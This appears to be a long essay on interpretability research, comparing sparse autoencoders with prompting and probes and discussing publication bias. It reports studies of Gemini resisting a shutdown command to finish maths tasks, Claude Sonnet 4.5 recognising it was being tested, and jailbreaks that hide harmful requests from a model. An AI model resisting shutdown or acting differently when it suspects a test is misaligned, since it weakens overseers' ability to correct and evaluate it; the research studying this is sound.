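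RePS also did well at keeping a concept out of a model's answers, which AxBench's steering score doesn't measure. Jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around a model's instructions, could defeat a prompt that forbade the concept, but suppression with RePS held up against them. Prompting's lead therefore depends partly on the benchmark scoring how well a method adds a concept and not how well it removes one under attack.

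*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) goes further by treating a prompt as something that changes activations and training a simpler model to reproduce the change in cases where the prompt worked. Ordinary steering uses the same strength $\alpha$ at every token. The new method still uses one direction but computes a separate strength for each token from the activations. It compares favourably with prompting on AxBench, though prompting remains better on IFEval, which has more complex instructions. So a single direction can reproduce part of a prompt's effect, and common steering methods had been applying that direction too crudely.

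The ranking of methods also depends on how detailed the request is. According to *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), activation steering can match or beat prompting when the requested trait is coarse, but it falls further behind as the request becomes more specific, while prompting stays about equally good. A prompt can spell out details that a single steering direction has little capacity to encode. A benchmark's choice of requests can therefore change the ranking, but this doesn't make AxBench unfair, because many real requests are specific.

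Whether prompting is a fair baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone choosing a tool can ignore the work that instruction training takes, since the developer has already done it. Someone asking whether an SAE has found structure that the model uses learns little from seeing it do worse than a prompt. Difference-in-means is a better baseline for that question, because it also works by adding a direction to the activations. Instruction training can't explain why the SAE does worse than difference-in-means, or why SAE probes do worse than ordinary ones.

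### The Gemini shutdown case

Visible evidence can also make an elaborate method unnecessary outside benchmarks. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, which could be a sign of a drive for self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes how the company's interpretability team investigated the behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

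The model runs a command to receive each maths problem and has to submit all its answers at the end. With the third problem, it learns that asking for the next one will shut it down, so if it complies, it can't submit its answers. The team counted the model as compliant only if it asked for the next problem immediately, and ran 1,000 episodes of each version:

- With no advance warning, it complied in 7% of episodes.
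- When the prompt warned that a shutdown message might come and told the model to comply, the rate was 84%.
- When the prompt also made clear that this instruction took precedence over all others, the rate was 100%.

The team found the final wording by reading the model's reasoning. When Gemini failed to comply despite the warning, it wrote that it needed to complete its main task or at least save its progress. Sometimes it ran no command at all, treating this as the way to accept the shutdown. The new prompt addressed both misunderstandings. Gemini had no failures in 1,000 episodes, so its true failure rate in this set-up is probably below 0.3%. Compliance stayed at 100% when the team told the model that it would be wiped and replaced, or when the shutdown came only after it had submitted its answers. The same clarified prompts also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, in 500 episodes each.

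Google DeepMind didn't need activations for any of this, but the team didn't also try an SAE, so the case is weaker evidence than a comparison would be. How well the fix works also depends on its wording. Palisade's own clarified prompts did not remove the behaviour completely, and in Google DeepMind's version of the test they worked less well than Google DeepMind's prompts. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, also reports that the behaviour varies with the strength, clarity and position of the instruction.

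A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that a model might recognise that avoiding shutdown helps it reach its goals and still give more weight to an explicit instruction. It would then resist under a vague prompt and comply under a clear one, as Gemini did. Google DeepMind's conclusion allows for this, since the team says only that the environment has too many confounders to provide good evidence of self-preservation. Reading the model's reasoning and rewording the prompt were enough to show how to stop the behaviour in this test, but they did not fully explain the model's motives.

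### Why losses on labelled tasks still count

In many safety problems, researchers already know which concept they are looking for and can easily get labels. Nanda gives an example from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's tests, but it had often realised that they were tests. Researchers wrote contrasting prompts, such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", took the difference between the model's activations on them, and subtracted it while the model ran. This seems to have stopped the model from treating the tests as tests, so the researchers could use them again. If most important problems are like this one, it matters little that SAEs might do better on others. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this objection and reply that discovery also matters, in fields from AI auditing to medicine.

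Elaborate methods still lose on some labelled tasks when both sides get the same help. In AxBench, ReFT-r1 and the SAE feature chosen with labels had the same target and examples, yet ReFT-r1 scored more than three times as high on steering. The gap must therefore come from how the two methods found their directions. ReFT-r1 was trained partly on steering, and the SAE was not.

The view is also hard to test. After any SAE loss, supporters can say that the benchmark gave away too much information. Peng and colleagues also say that SAEs may prove useful for known concepts, so an SAE win on a labelled task wouldn't count against them either. Only discovery tasks can test their view, and only if they say beforehand which task an SAE should win, against which baseline and by how much. They list suitable questions, such as which symptoms in medical records predict a patient's outcome and what information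 from court hearings judges use in bail decisions, but the list doesn't include a baseline to beat or a result that would change their minds.

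## The case that publication incentives explain it

Readers only see the comparisons that researchers chose to write up and that reviewers or an online audience found interesting. If all these groups prefer papers with a clear winner, the published record will overstate the advantage of whichever side is ahead at the time, even if every experiment was honestly run.

Publication incentives can produce this pattern in two stages. At first, a new method has to beat something to be published, so papers with weak baselines get through more easily than papers with strong ones. Once elaborate methods have a reputation, a paper in which a simple baseline beats them is also newsworthy. Two papers on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) both announce a winner in their titles. The full title of AxBench ends *Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders*. Jørgensen and Hansen replied with a paper whose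 title ends *Actually, Sparse Autoencoders Can Outperform Simple Baselines*, although their SAEs still scored below prompting.

### What the filter does to a result

Suppose a new method is no better than its baseline, so each team's measured gain is pure noise, normally distributed with a standard error of 1 point. If teams publish only gains above 1 point, about 16% of them will publish. Boulesteix and Eugster (2012), in *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences*, imagine ten teams with the same useless idea. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing. One gets a good result by chance, another adjusts the method until it beats the baseline, and both publish.

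The average published gain is

$$E[X\mid X>c] = \mu + s\,\frac{\varphi(a)}{1-\Phi(a)}, \qquad a=\frac{c-\mu}{s}$$

where $\mu$ is the true gain, $s$ the standard error and $c$ the threshold for publication, and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the normal density and cumulative distribution as before. With $\mu = 0$ and $s = c = 1$, this comes to 0.242 / 0.159, or about 1.5 points. If someone repeats the experiment on fresh data and reports whatever comes out, the expected gain is zero. The effect resembles the gain from trying many configurations, but here the tries belong to different teams, so no single team can see the selection or correct for it.

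The same formula gives the inflation for methods that really are better:

| True gain | Share published | Average published gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 84% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 98% | 3.1 |

The filter barely affects a gain of three standard errors, so it matters most for small gains in noisy tests. Readers often can't tell whether a reported gain is of this kind. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) audited papers that use a language model to judge competing systems, as AxBench does. Where the questions applied, about 20% of papers reported replication and 46% reported uncertainty.

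The filter also favours weak baselines. Suppose again that the method is no better than a well-tuned baseline, but the team's baseline scores 2 points less than it would if well tuned. The measured gain then averages 2 points, and 84% of such papers pass, compared with 16% of those with a well-tuned baseline. If half of all teams have weak baselines and half have well-tuned ones, 84% of the published papers will have weak baselines, even though no team chose one in order to get published.

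Critics' results go through a similar filter. Suppose a method has a true advantage of 1 point, and critics publish only when it fails to show any advantage. That happens 16% of the time, and in the published critiques the method is half a point behind on average. If the two methods are instead equally good, and each side publishes only leads of more than 1 point, proponents' early papers will show the elaborate method ahead by 1.5 points on average, and critics' later ones will show the baseline ahead by the same amount. Selective publication alone would produce this apparent reversal.

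### Audits of published baselines

The best-documented case comes from physics. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, looked for every article that compares the speed of machine-learning and standard numerical solvers for the equations of fluid flow. They found 82, and machine learning was faster in 76 of them. They called a baseline weak if the standard solver was needlessly slow for the problem, or if it was computing a more accurate answer than the machine-learning solver when it could have run faster at a coarser resolution. Of the 76 articles, 60 used a weak baseline. Those with strong baselines tended to report smaller gains, as we would expect from the filter.

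McGreivy and Hakim re-ran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard solver won seven. In one of the other three, the speed-up fell from the claimed thousandfold to sevenfold. McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited articles, so the seven-in-ten rate may not hold for other articles.

They also observed selective reporting separately from weak baselines. One popular type of neural solver is known to be slower than standard methods, so its users have no speedup to report. In a random sample of 60 papers on that type, 5 mentioned speed relative to standard solvers in the abstract, compared with 61 of the 76 papers claiming a win.

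The audit closest to alignment research examined methods for training language models to reason. The plain recipe is to fine-tune the model on worked solutions, then use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers as it attempts problems itself. Papers on several newer methods that mix the two steps reported better results. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of that advantage to two bugs in widely used training software. The software splits each batch of examples into pieces to save memory, but the worse bug made the model learn only from the first piece. Fixing both bugs raised the fine-tuned model's average score from 48.3 to 54.0.

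With correct software, the plain recipe averaged 57.0 on six maths benchmarks, 3.8 points above the best published score among five mixed methods. On three benchmarks from other subjects, it came second, 2.6 points behind. Limozin and colleagues re-ran only two of the five methods, once each, and did not re-run the strongest rival.

The worse bug entered the software by accident in September 2024, but incentives help explain why it lasted. The mixed methods ran on different software, so the bug lowered only the baseline's score, and a poor baseline score attracts less scrutiny. Several papers then built on the same set-up, so their agreement that the baseline was weak came from a shared mistake. In the strongest rival's paper, the problem was tuning. Its fine-tuning baseline had a learning rate a tenth as large as the one Limozin and colleagues used, and with better settings the method's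 lead over fine-tuning alone fell from 7.6 points to 2.1. The incentive explanation therefore overlaps with the tuning explanation.

Some gains remain after a fair comparison. Podstawski (2026), in *Big Claims, Small Margins*, looked at methods that use language models to classify items in a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations. His baseline, which needs little compute, classified each item by its words and then adjusted the answer using its neighbours. He tried 50 configurations of the baseline in each search and compared it with the best published result on each of 24 tasks. The baseline beat the published result or came within 3 points of it on 15 tasks. But the published method was significantly better on 12 of the 22 tasks where significance could be tested, and on data from Reddit it led by nearly 11 points.

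The record is worse in model design. *The novelty exposed* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which Narang and colleagues tested many proposed changes to the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, in one shared implementation. Most brought no improvement there, and a 2026 follow-up on models with 1 to 3 billion weights had the same result.

### Errors that favour the critics

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers from 2025 that claimed to improve language models' reasoning through reinforcement learning. In most of them, the model's reported score before this training was well below official or standardised figures. One paper reported a starting score of about 49% on a set of 500 maths problems, while a standardised evaluation had found 64.3%. The paper reported a gain of 21.4 points from training with random rewards. If the model started at 64.3%,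 the gain would be about 6 points.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* pointed out that a better test procedure might add 15 points both before and after training, which would leave the gain from training unchanged. Chandak and colleagues agreed that ideally they would have tested all the models in the same way, but said that as far as they knew the trained models weren't public. The commenter had first read the post as a takedown but later concluded only that the seven papers gave too little evidence for their claims.

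Podstawski found a more serious problem in a critical paper by Petkar and colleagues. They had reported that language models given only the text of scientific papers classified them with just 29% accuracy, and concluded that the citation links were sufficient without the text. In their released code, the texts and labels are in different orders. Podstawski trained a simple word-based classifier on the mismatched data and got 29% accuracy; with the correct order, he got 81%. He could not establish that this code produced the published figure. Still, a critic who expects text to be useless will be slow to question a score of 29%, just as an inventor is slow to question a rival's bad result.

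### Neutral comparisons

As a remedy, Boulesteix and Eugster propose neutral comparison studies, run by people with no stake in any of the methods. They ask that the comparison be the main point of the article, that the authors be reasonably impartial, and that they choose the methods, datasets and criteria on stated grounds. AxBench fails the first condition because it introduces a new method, ReFT-r1. Ignoring ReFT-r1 and reading only the ranking of the methods that Wu and colleagues did not invent may not solve the problem. Boulesteix and Eugster warn against relying on this shortcut, because authors put most of their energy into the new method and the others may all do worse than they could.

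Neutral studies suggest how large the bias is. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka et al., 2021) compared how new methods did in the papers that introduced them and in later papers by neutral authors. The new method beat the older one in 18 of 19 comparisons (95%) in the introducing papers and in 64% of neutral comparisons. New methods would win 50% if they were no better than old ones, so about two thirds of their apparent advantage disappeared. Counting individual experiments instead of papers gives lower win rates, but the advantage shrinks by nearly the same proportion. Win rates don't show how much of the size of a gain survives.

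Not all of that drop comes from bias. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, took two pairs of methods for analysing biological data and tested each method with the study design that its rival's inventors had used. Three of the four did worse than in the papers that introduced them, mainly because the datasets were different. Inventors may test on the kind of data they know and built the method for. The same could be true of an SAE that does well on its developers' examples and badly on AxBench, which would support the benchmark explanation.

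Fixing the plan in advance should remove much of the selection, and where people have tried it, fewer studies report success. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison in psychology by Scheel and colleagues: 96% of 152 ordinary papers reported a positive result, but only 44% of 71 papers that journals had promised to publish whatever the outcome. (Researchers may also choose that format for riskier hypotheses, which would widen the gap.)

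*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar contrast in its audit of papers on SMOTE and related techniques. SMOTE creates artificial examples of a rare class. Of 69 papers that propose a method, 68 report it as the best overall, and the exception is the only one with a preregistered protocol. In a large independent benchmark of 85 such methods, the ten best had average AUROCs between 0.901 and 0.904, so the choice among them hardly matters.

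### How interpretability chose SAEs

In most of machine learning, a new method has to show a gain on some benchmark, even if the baseline is weak, but a new interpretability method may not have to beat anything. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) says that papers can be accepted for methodological novelty alone and that many lack rigorous comparisons with alternatives. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) says that replications and negative results often don't fit the format of a paper and end up scattered across forum threads and chat servers.

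Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote AxBench, thinks the field settled on SAEs before anyone had compared them properly. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) calls interpretability one of his very favourite research areas but admits that he can't yet point to a success in AI safety. In 2026 he was harder on SAEs, saying that people had spoken of them and interpretability as if they were the same thing until March 2025. By his account, this followed a May 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic amplified SAE features related to the Golden Gate Bridge, so that a version of its model Claude kept bringing up the bridge. Anthropic did not compare the method with prompting. Potts had objected publicly in August 2024 that SAEs had no record of successes to justify neglecting the other options.

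Potts also says that most negative evaluations of SAEs carried little weight until influential SAE researchers became critical themselves, and that opinion then swung too far the other way. More charitably, people may have been reacting to three disappointing results in a row, regardless of who published them. AxBench came out in January 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues' probing paper in February, and Google DeepMind's own negative results in March.

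Potts thinks benchmarks let an unknown group with an odd idea get attention by pointing to a score, whereas large laboratories get attention for whatever they publish. Benchmarks can also be cheap to build. He estimates that training Google DeepMind's public SAEs for the Gemma models would cost more than $200,000 in computing, while his group built AxBench in a few months on very little money. He is an interested party, since he advised AxBench's lead authors and works on methods that compete with SAEs.

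Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic argue against early benchmarks because interpretability researchers are still working out their goals and need room to explore without fixed metrics or settled conventions about what counts as a result. If the field had optimised for AxBench's steering score, for example, it might have dropped SAEs before finding out whether they were good for discovery. A public benchmark also restarts the first stage of the filter. Papers such as *Steer Like the LLM* report results that compare favourably with the benchmark's prompting score, while teams that fall short of it have less to write about.

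Potts is somewhat sympathetic to this argument and agrees that benchmarks can keep people refining old ideas. But he began his career in linguistics, where Noam Chomsky's Minimalism has been a "program", and not yet a theory, for more than thirty years. He worries that a field without benchmarks follows fashion, and that popular groups then get attention no matter what they do. On the narrower question of SAEs, he seems to be right. Anthropic didn't need a benchmark to show that a feature could make Claude talk about a bridge, but other researchers needed a comparison before they put most of their effort into SAEs. A prompt asking for the same behaviour would have been an easy one to start with.

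Google DeepMind's team admits to being drawn to "fancy" techniques, and that attraction is partly a matter of taste. People enjoy building complicated things and would probably keep doing so even if every journal accepted null results, so publication incentives may not be the main reason researchers choose elaborate methods.

### Ties from people who wanted a win

Publication incentives explain well why first claims about elaborate methods are overstated, but they explain the later comparisons less well. Subhash and Josh wanted SAEs to win, yet ended up reversing their own positive result. By 2025, a negative result about SAEs may have been easier to publish, but that doesn't explain why the SAEs' advantage kept disappearing while the two were still looking for one.

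The gaps are also so large that they are hard to explain as chance results selected for publication. On AxBench, prompting leads the SAE by 0.729 points. With 500 concepts per setting, the standard error of that lead is probably below 0.03, which would put the lead more than 20 standard errors from zero. No realistic number of unpublished studies would make a chance result that large likely. Selection could still have affected which tasks critics chose to test, since the standard error covers only noise within a benchmark.

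If critics had picked unusually hard tasks for SAEs, though, SAE researchers should have found favourable ones, since they had the motive and the tools. They could have published a clear win over prompting or a well-built probe on a labelled task at any time, as an ordinary success in 2024 or as a surprising rebuttal after AxBench. It is therefore much less plausible that unpublished wins explain the SAEs' poor record than that unpublished losses explain their early reputation.

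## The case that mechanistic methods have real limits

Nobody has published a clear win for SAEs on a labelled task, perhaps because SAEs can't produce one. On this view, the features they find are only loosely related to the ones the model uses. Much of the argument follows from how people train SAEs, and several teams have tested it directly.

### What the training rewards

SAEs depend on the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a model stores many more features than there are numbers in its activations, and that only a few of them are active at a time. In the notation of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, an activation is then

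$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

where the $f_j$ are the directions the model itself uses and most of the $a_j$ are zero. The SAE tries to rebuild $x$ from directions $d_j$ of its own, the rows of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each weighted by its activity $z_j$. Its loss is the squared error of the copy plus a penalty. A common version of the penalty, $\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$, adds up the activities instead of counting the active features, because training needs a penalty that changes smoothly and a count changes in jumps.

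SAE researchers hope that a dictionary which rebuilds activations from few features will contain the model's own directions. But neither part of the loss depends on the $f_j$, which nobody knows, or on any later use of the features, so a different dictionary can have a lower loss. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) gives the example of a general feature for words that start with L and a specific feature for "lion". Suppose the two directions are at right angles and both have an activity of 1 on the word "lion". An SAE that has learned both directions has a total activity of 2 on that word. If its "lion" direction instead points halfway between the two, it can rebuild the same activation from that one feature with an activity of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the mixed direction has the lower loss.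 The feature for words that start with L then stays inactive on "lion", and anyone who uses it as a detector will miss that word.

This is known as feature absorption, and more careful training wouldn't prevent it, because the mixed direction has the lower loss. A related problem affects features that always appear together. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate two such features without further assumptions. Labelled examples in which only one of the two appears could provide the missing information, but an SAE doesn't use labels.

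The loss also gives little weight to rare concepts. If a feature has strength $c$ and is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens, leaving it out adds about $pc^2$ to the average squared error. A concept that appears once in 100,000 tokens therefore counts for a thousandth as much as an equally strong one that appears once in 100, even if the rare concept is the one a safety researcher cares about.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs find the right features by building artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of them to make each activation. They gave the SAEs settings that matched the data, with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones. When all the true features were equally common, one standard design, BatchTopK, reproduced about 67% of the variance in the activations, but only 3 of the 3,200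 true features had a close match in its dictionary, meaning a cosine similarity above 0.8 (identical directions have a cosine of 1, and directions at right angles have 0).

In a more realistic version, the most common features were active on about one activation in 16 and the rarest on one in 300,000. All four SAE designs the team tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common. With frequencies this uneven, the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all feature activity, so an SAE can explain much of the variance and do well on its loss while missing nearly all the rare features.

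The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43% of the features in the realistic version and 99.9% when all features were equally common. It keeps a fixed number of features active for every activation, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues think the stricter rule leaves less room for alternative solutions. So the other three designs' poor results don't show that every SAE must fail even when activations satisfy the superposition hypothesis exactly. The artificial features were active independently of one another, which makes the task easier than with a real model.

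### The information argument

If SAE features can only lose information, as Peng and colleagues argued, any advantage of an SAE probe over an ordinary one has to come from inductive bias.

The size of that bias is visible in the equations. An SAE probe that reads a small set $S$ of features computes the score

$$s = \sum_{j\in S} w_j z_j$$

As long as the same features in $S$ are active, each active $z_j$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$ plus a constant, so $s$ is too. An ordinary linear probe could learn the same weights. The SAE probe differs in that its features can switch on and off, and it has perhaps 20 weights to set instead of roughly 3,500. Having so few weights should help if the dictionary contains the right features, but if they are missing, the probe has to use the wrong ones.

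In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of this idea. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn. Noise is specific to the training examples, and a probe trained on enough data can avoid fitting it. Spurious correlations hold throughout the training distribution but fail elsewhere, while the true signal holds everywhere. An SAE probe with a good inductive bias should rely on the true signal rather than on spurious correlations, which can be tested with data from outside the training distribution.

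The team trained probes for a practical task, detecting whether a user's request has a harmful purpose. The probes read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. A harmful request kept that label even if a jailbreak hid its purpose and fooled the model. The training data combined harmful requests from one dataset with harmless ones from another, and some of the harmful requests included one of four jailbreaks. The team also paired alarming text with instructions that made the request harmless, such as asking only how many words the text contains. The unfamiliar test set used other datasets, two new jailbreaks and two new harmless instructions, such as repeating a text in capitals. The team used 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the unfamiliar test set.

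An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe on the best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probe fitted the training data and did well on new examples of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected SAEs to do best. The original SAEs' training data contained no chat responses, so the team trained them further on chats, but this closed only about half of the gap.

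The team then trained probes on the whole reconstruction $\hat{x}$, with no limit on the number of features. On familiar data, these probes were within 0.003 of probes on the original activations. On the unfamiliar prompts, they lost 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the retrained ones. A loss of 0.048 from 0.999 means the probe misorders about 5 pairs in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. The SAE had discarded some of the information that helps a probe generalize to new jailbreaks, or at least made that information harder to use.

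SAEs contributed something to the linear probe's success by exposing flaws in the data. In an early version, one of the best SAE features for separating the two classes was active on question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed such differences before training the final probes, including the linear one. Smith and colleagues think they could plausibly have found these flaws without SAEs, given more time.

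Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment doesn't test whether SAEs decompose activations correctly. He argued that the team had instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false even with a perfect SAE. This seems right about the probes on 20 features, but it doesn't explain why probes did worse on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. A perfect SAE would reconstruct each activation exactly, so a probe on the reconstruction would do as well as a probe on the original.

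A commenter on the post suggested that the model may have its own concept that overlaps almost completely with harmful intent as the datasets define it, and that the SAE may have found the model's version. A probe on that feature would then make mistakes wherever the two concepts differ. The commenter proposed using the probes to predict what the model does, such as whether it will refuse, because the model's own concept should be more useful for that. If the commenter is right, part of the gap comes from how the benchmark defines harmful intent rather than from a limit of the SAE.

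Smith and colleagues proposed several explanations but couldn't decide between them. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts. The SAE may have learned the basic concepts badly, or it may lack some of the directions. Or it may represent the spurious correlations as clearly as the true signal, in which case sparsity gives no reason to prefer either.

After this study, the team stopped prioritising basic SAE research and speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs. It turned to comparing related models, studying models trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length. In his answer to Marks, Nanda gave further reasons for the change. Other attempts to use SAEs for useful tasks had failed, known flaws such as absorption were accumulating, and the few successes seemed contrived or were cases of discovery. He would have been content if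 SAE probes had been slightly worse than linear ones, but the gap was large enough to suggest that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

### Different runs, different features

If an SAE found the model's own features, a second SAE trained on the same data should find them too. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They then matched the features of the two SAEs one-to-one so that the matched directions were as similar as possible. They did this once for the decoder directions, which rebuild the activation, and once for the encoder directions, which determine when a feature is active. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

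SAEs with about 33,000 features trained on a small model, Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features with each other, while SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3.1 8B shared only 30%. Training more SAEs increased the number of features with a match, but slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no match in the other eight.

Many of the unshared features made sense to a reader. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict when the feature was active with 87% accuracy. The closest feature in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and a vague description about characters inside longer words. An auditor with only the second SAE could easily have concluded that the model has no feature for the country names. This is a serious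 problem for someone who hopes to list all of a model's features and check that none represents lying.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss having many local optima, so that training settles in a different one depending on where it starts. SAEs trained with the penalty $\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$ agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did, and longer training increased the agreement. Larger SAEs agreed less, so scale may not solve the problem.

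*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that an unstable feature rarely reappears in another run, but the low-dimensional space that such features span together does. Different runs can therefore describe the same space with different directions. The paper also reports that the stable features account for most of the dictionary's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features are therefore less of a problem for a researcher who uses the whole dictionary than for one who labels a single feature and steers with it. Barez and colleagues note that combining results from several runs makes them more robust but takes more compute.

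More training data also helps. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of the features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Yet the SAE trained on 5 million tokens was close to the reference at reconstructing activations and at classifying texts with a single feature. Two SAEs with almost no features in common can therefore score nearly the same on these tasks.

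Ghosh and colleagues also proved that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data converges to the same features as one trained on all of it, provided that four conditions hold:

- both have the same training objective
- sampling error disappears as the data grow
- training actually reaches the best solution
- the best solution is unique, apart from the order of the features

The many local optima that Paulo and Belrose describe make the condition about training doubtful. Even if all four conditions held, the theorem would only guarantee that the runs reach the same result. In the "lion" example, every run could learn the same mixed direction.

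Instability may help explain why SAE probes do badly on concepts that people chose, because a given SAE may lack the relevant feature. It explains less of the result on AxBench, because Wu and colleagues took those concepts from the labels of SAE features.

### Partly random SAEs

With a real model, nobody knows the true features, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues checked whether these scores depend on what the SAE has learned, by preventing parts of it from learning. They built three such versions:

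- In the frozen decoder, the directions $d_j$ stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that decide which texts activate a feature stay random. The SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.

The idea for the soft-frozen version came from observing an SAE during training. After 5% of training, the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its directions were still close to their initial values.

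In the paper's main comparison, the best partly random version scores close to the fully trained SAE on all three tests. In the interpretability test, one language model describes a feature and a second uses the description to predict which texts activate it. The partly random version scores 0.87 and the trained SAE 0.90. On classifying texts by a single feature, they score 0.69 and 0.72. The editing test tries to change one fact about a subject without disturbing others, for example making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The partly random version scores slightly higher on this test, at 0.73 against 0.72.

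These pairs take a different version for different scores. The full results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B are more mixed:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within reach of any of its 73,728 directions is below $10^{-315}$. But a direction can be useful without matching a feature exactly. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start can still have a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have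 a cosine of about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a good deal, so its success in editing is weak evidence about random features. When the team raised the minimum cosine with the start from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 maximum to 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681.

The frozen decoder's probing score is harder to explain away. Guessing scores 0.5, and the frozen decoder, whose directions are completely random, achieves 87% of the trained SAE's improvement over that. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by accident, so a good probing score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's concepts. If training adds so little on this test, it is unsurprising that a direction computed from labels does better than the SAE.

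Training does improve SAEs. Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better than partly random versions in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. At layer 19 of Gemma, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.806 on probing, compared with 0.758 for the best partly random version. TopK, which did well on artificial data, had no special advantage over its own partly random versions on real activations.

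The interpretability score has a similar weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary SAEs on randomised Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the original representations of words, and in a third, they used the model as it was before any training. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word.

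In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. This is probably because a random network's activations still carry information about the input word. A feature that is active on percent signs is easy to describe and predict, whether or not the model has learned anything about percentages.

Heap and colleagues did find one clear difference. In trained models, features depend less on individual words in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas, while in random models they remain tied to one word or a few. The gap between the two was also wider in the smallest models. In earlier work on chess-playing models, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. The usual average score doesn't measure how abstract a feature is, so a dictionary of trivial features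 can do well on it.

### Causal methods that can find anything

These results concern SAEs, but some other mechanistic methods can fail in a different way, by finding structure that isn't there. Causal methods start with a hypothesis about the steps of a model's computation and test it by intervening on the model's activations. Suppose a model computes (4 + 1) × 3 = 15, and a researcher suspects that some part of its activations holds the sum, 5. The researcher runs the model on (2 + 5) × 6 and copies that part of the activations into the first run. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now answer 7 × 3 = 21. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

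A variable is rarely stored in only a few of the activation's numbers, so the researcher first transforms the activation with a function $\phi$, swaps part of the result, and transforms it back. In distributed alignment search (DAS), a widely used method, $\phi$ is a rotation learned from examples. But the definition of a causal abstraction also allows $\phi$ to be more complex.

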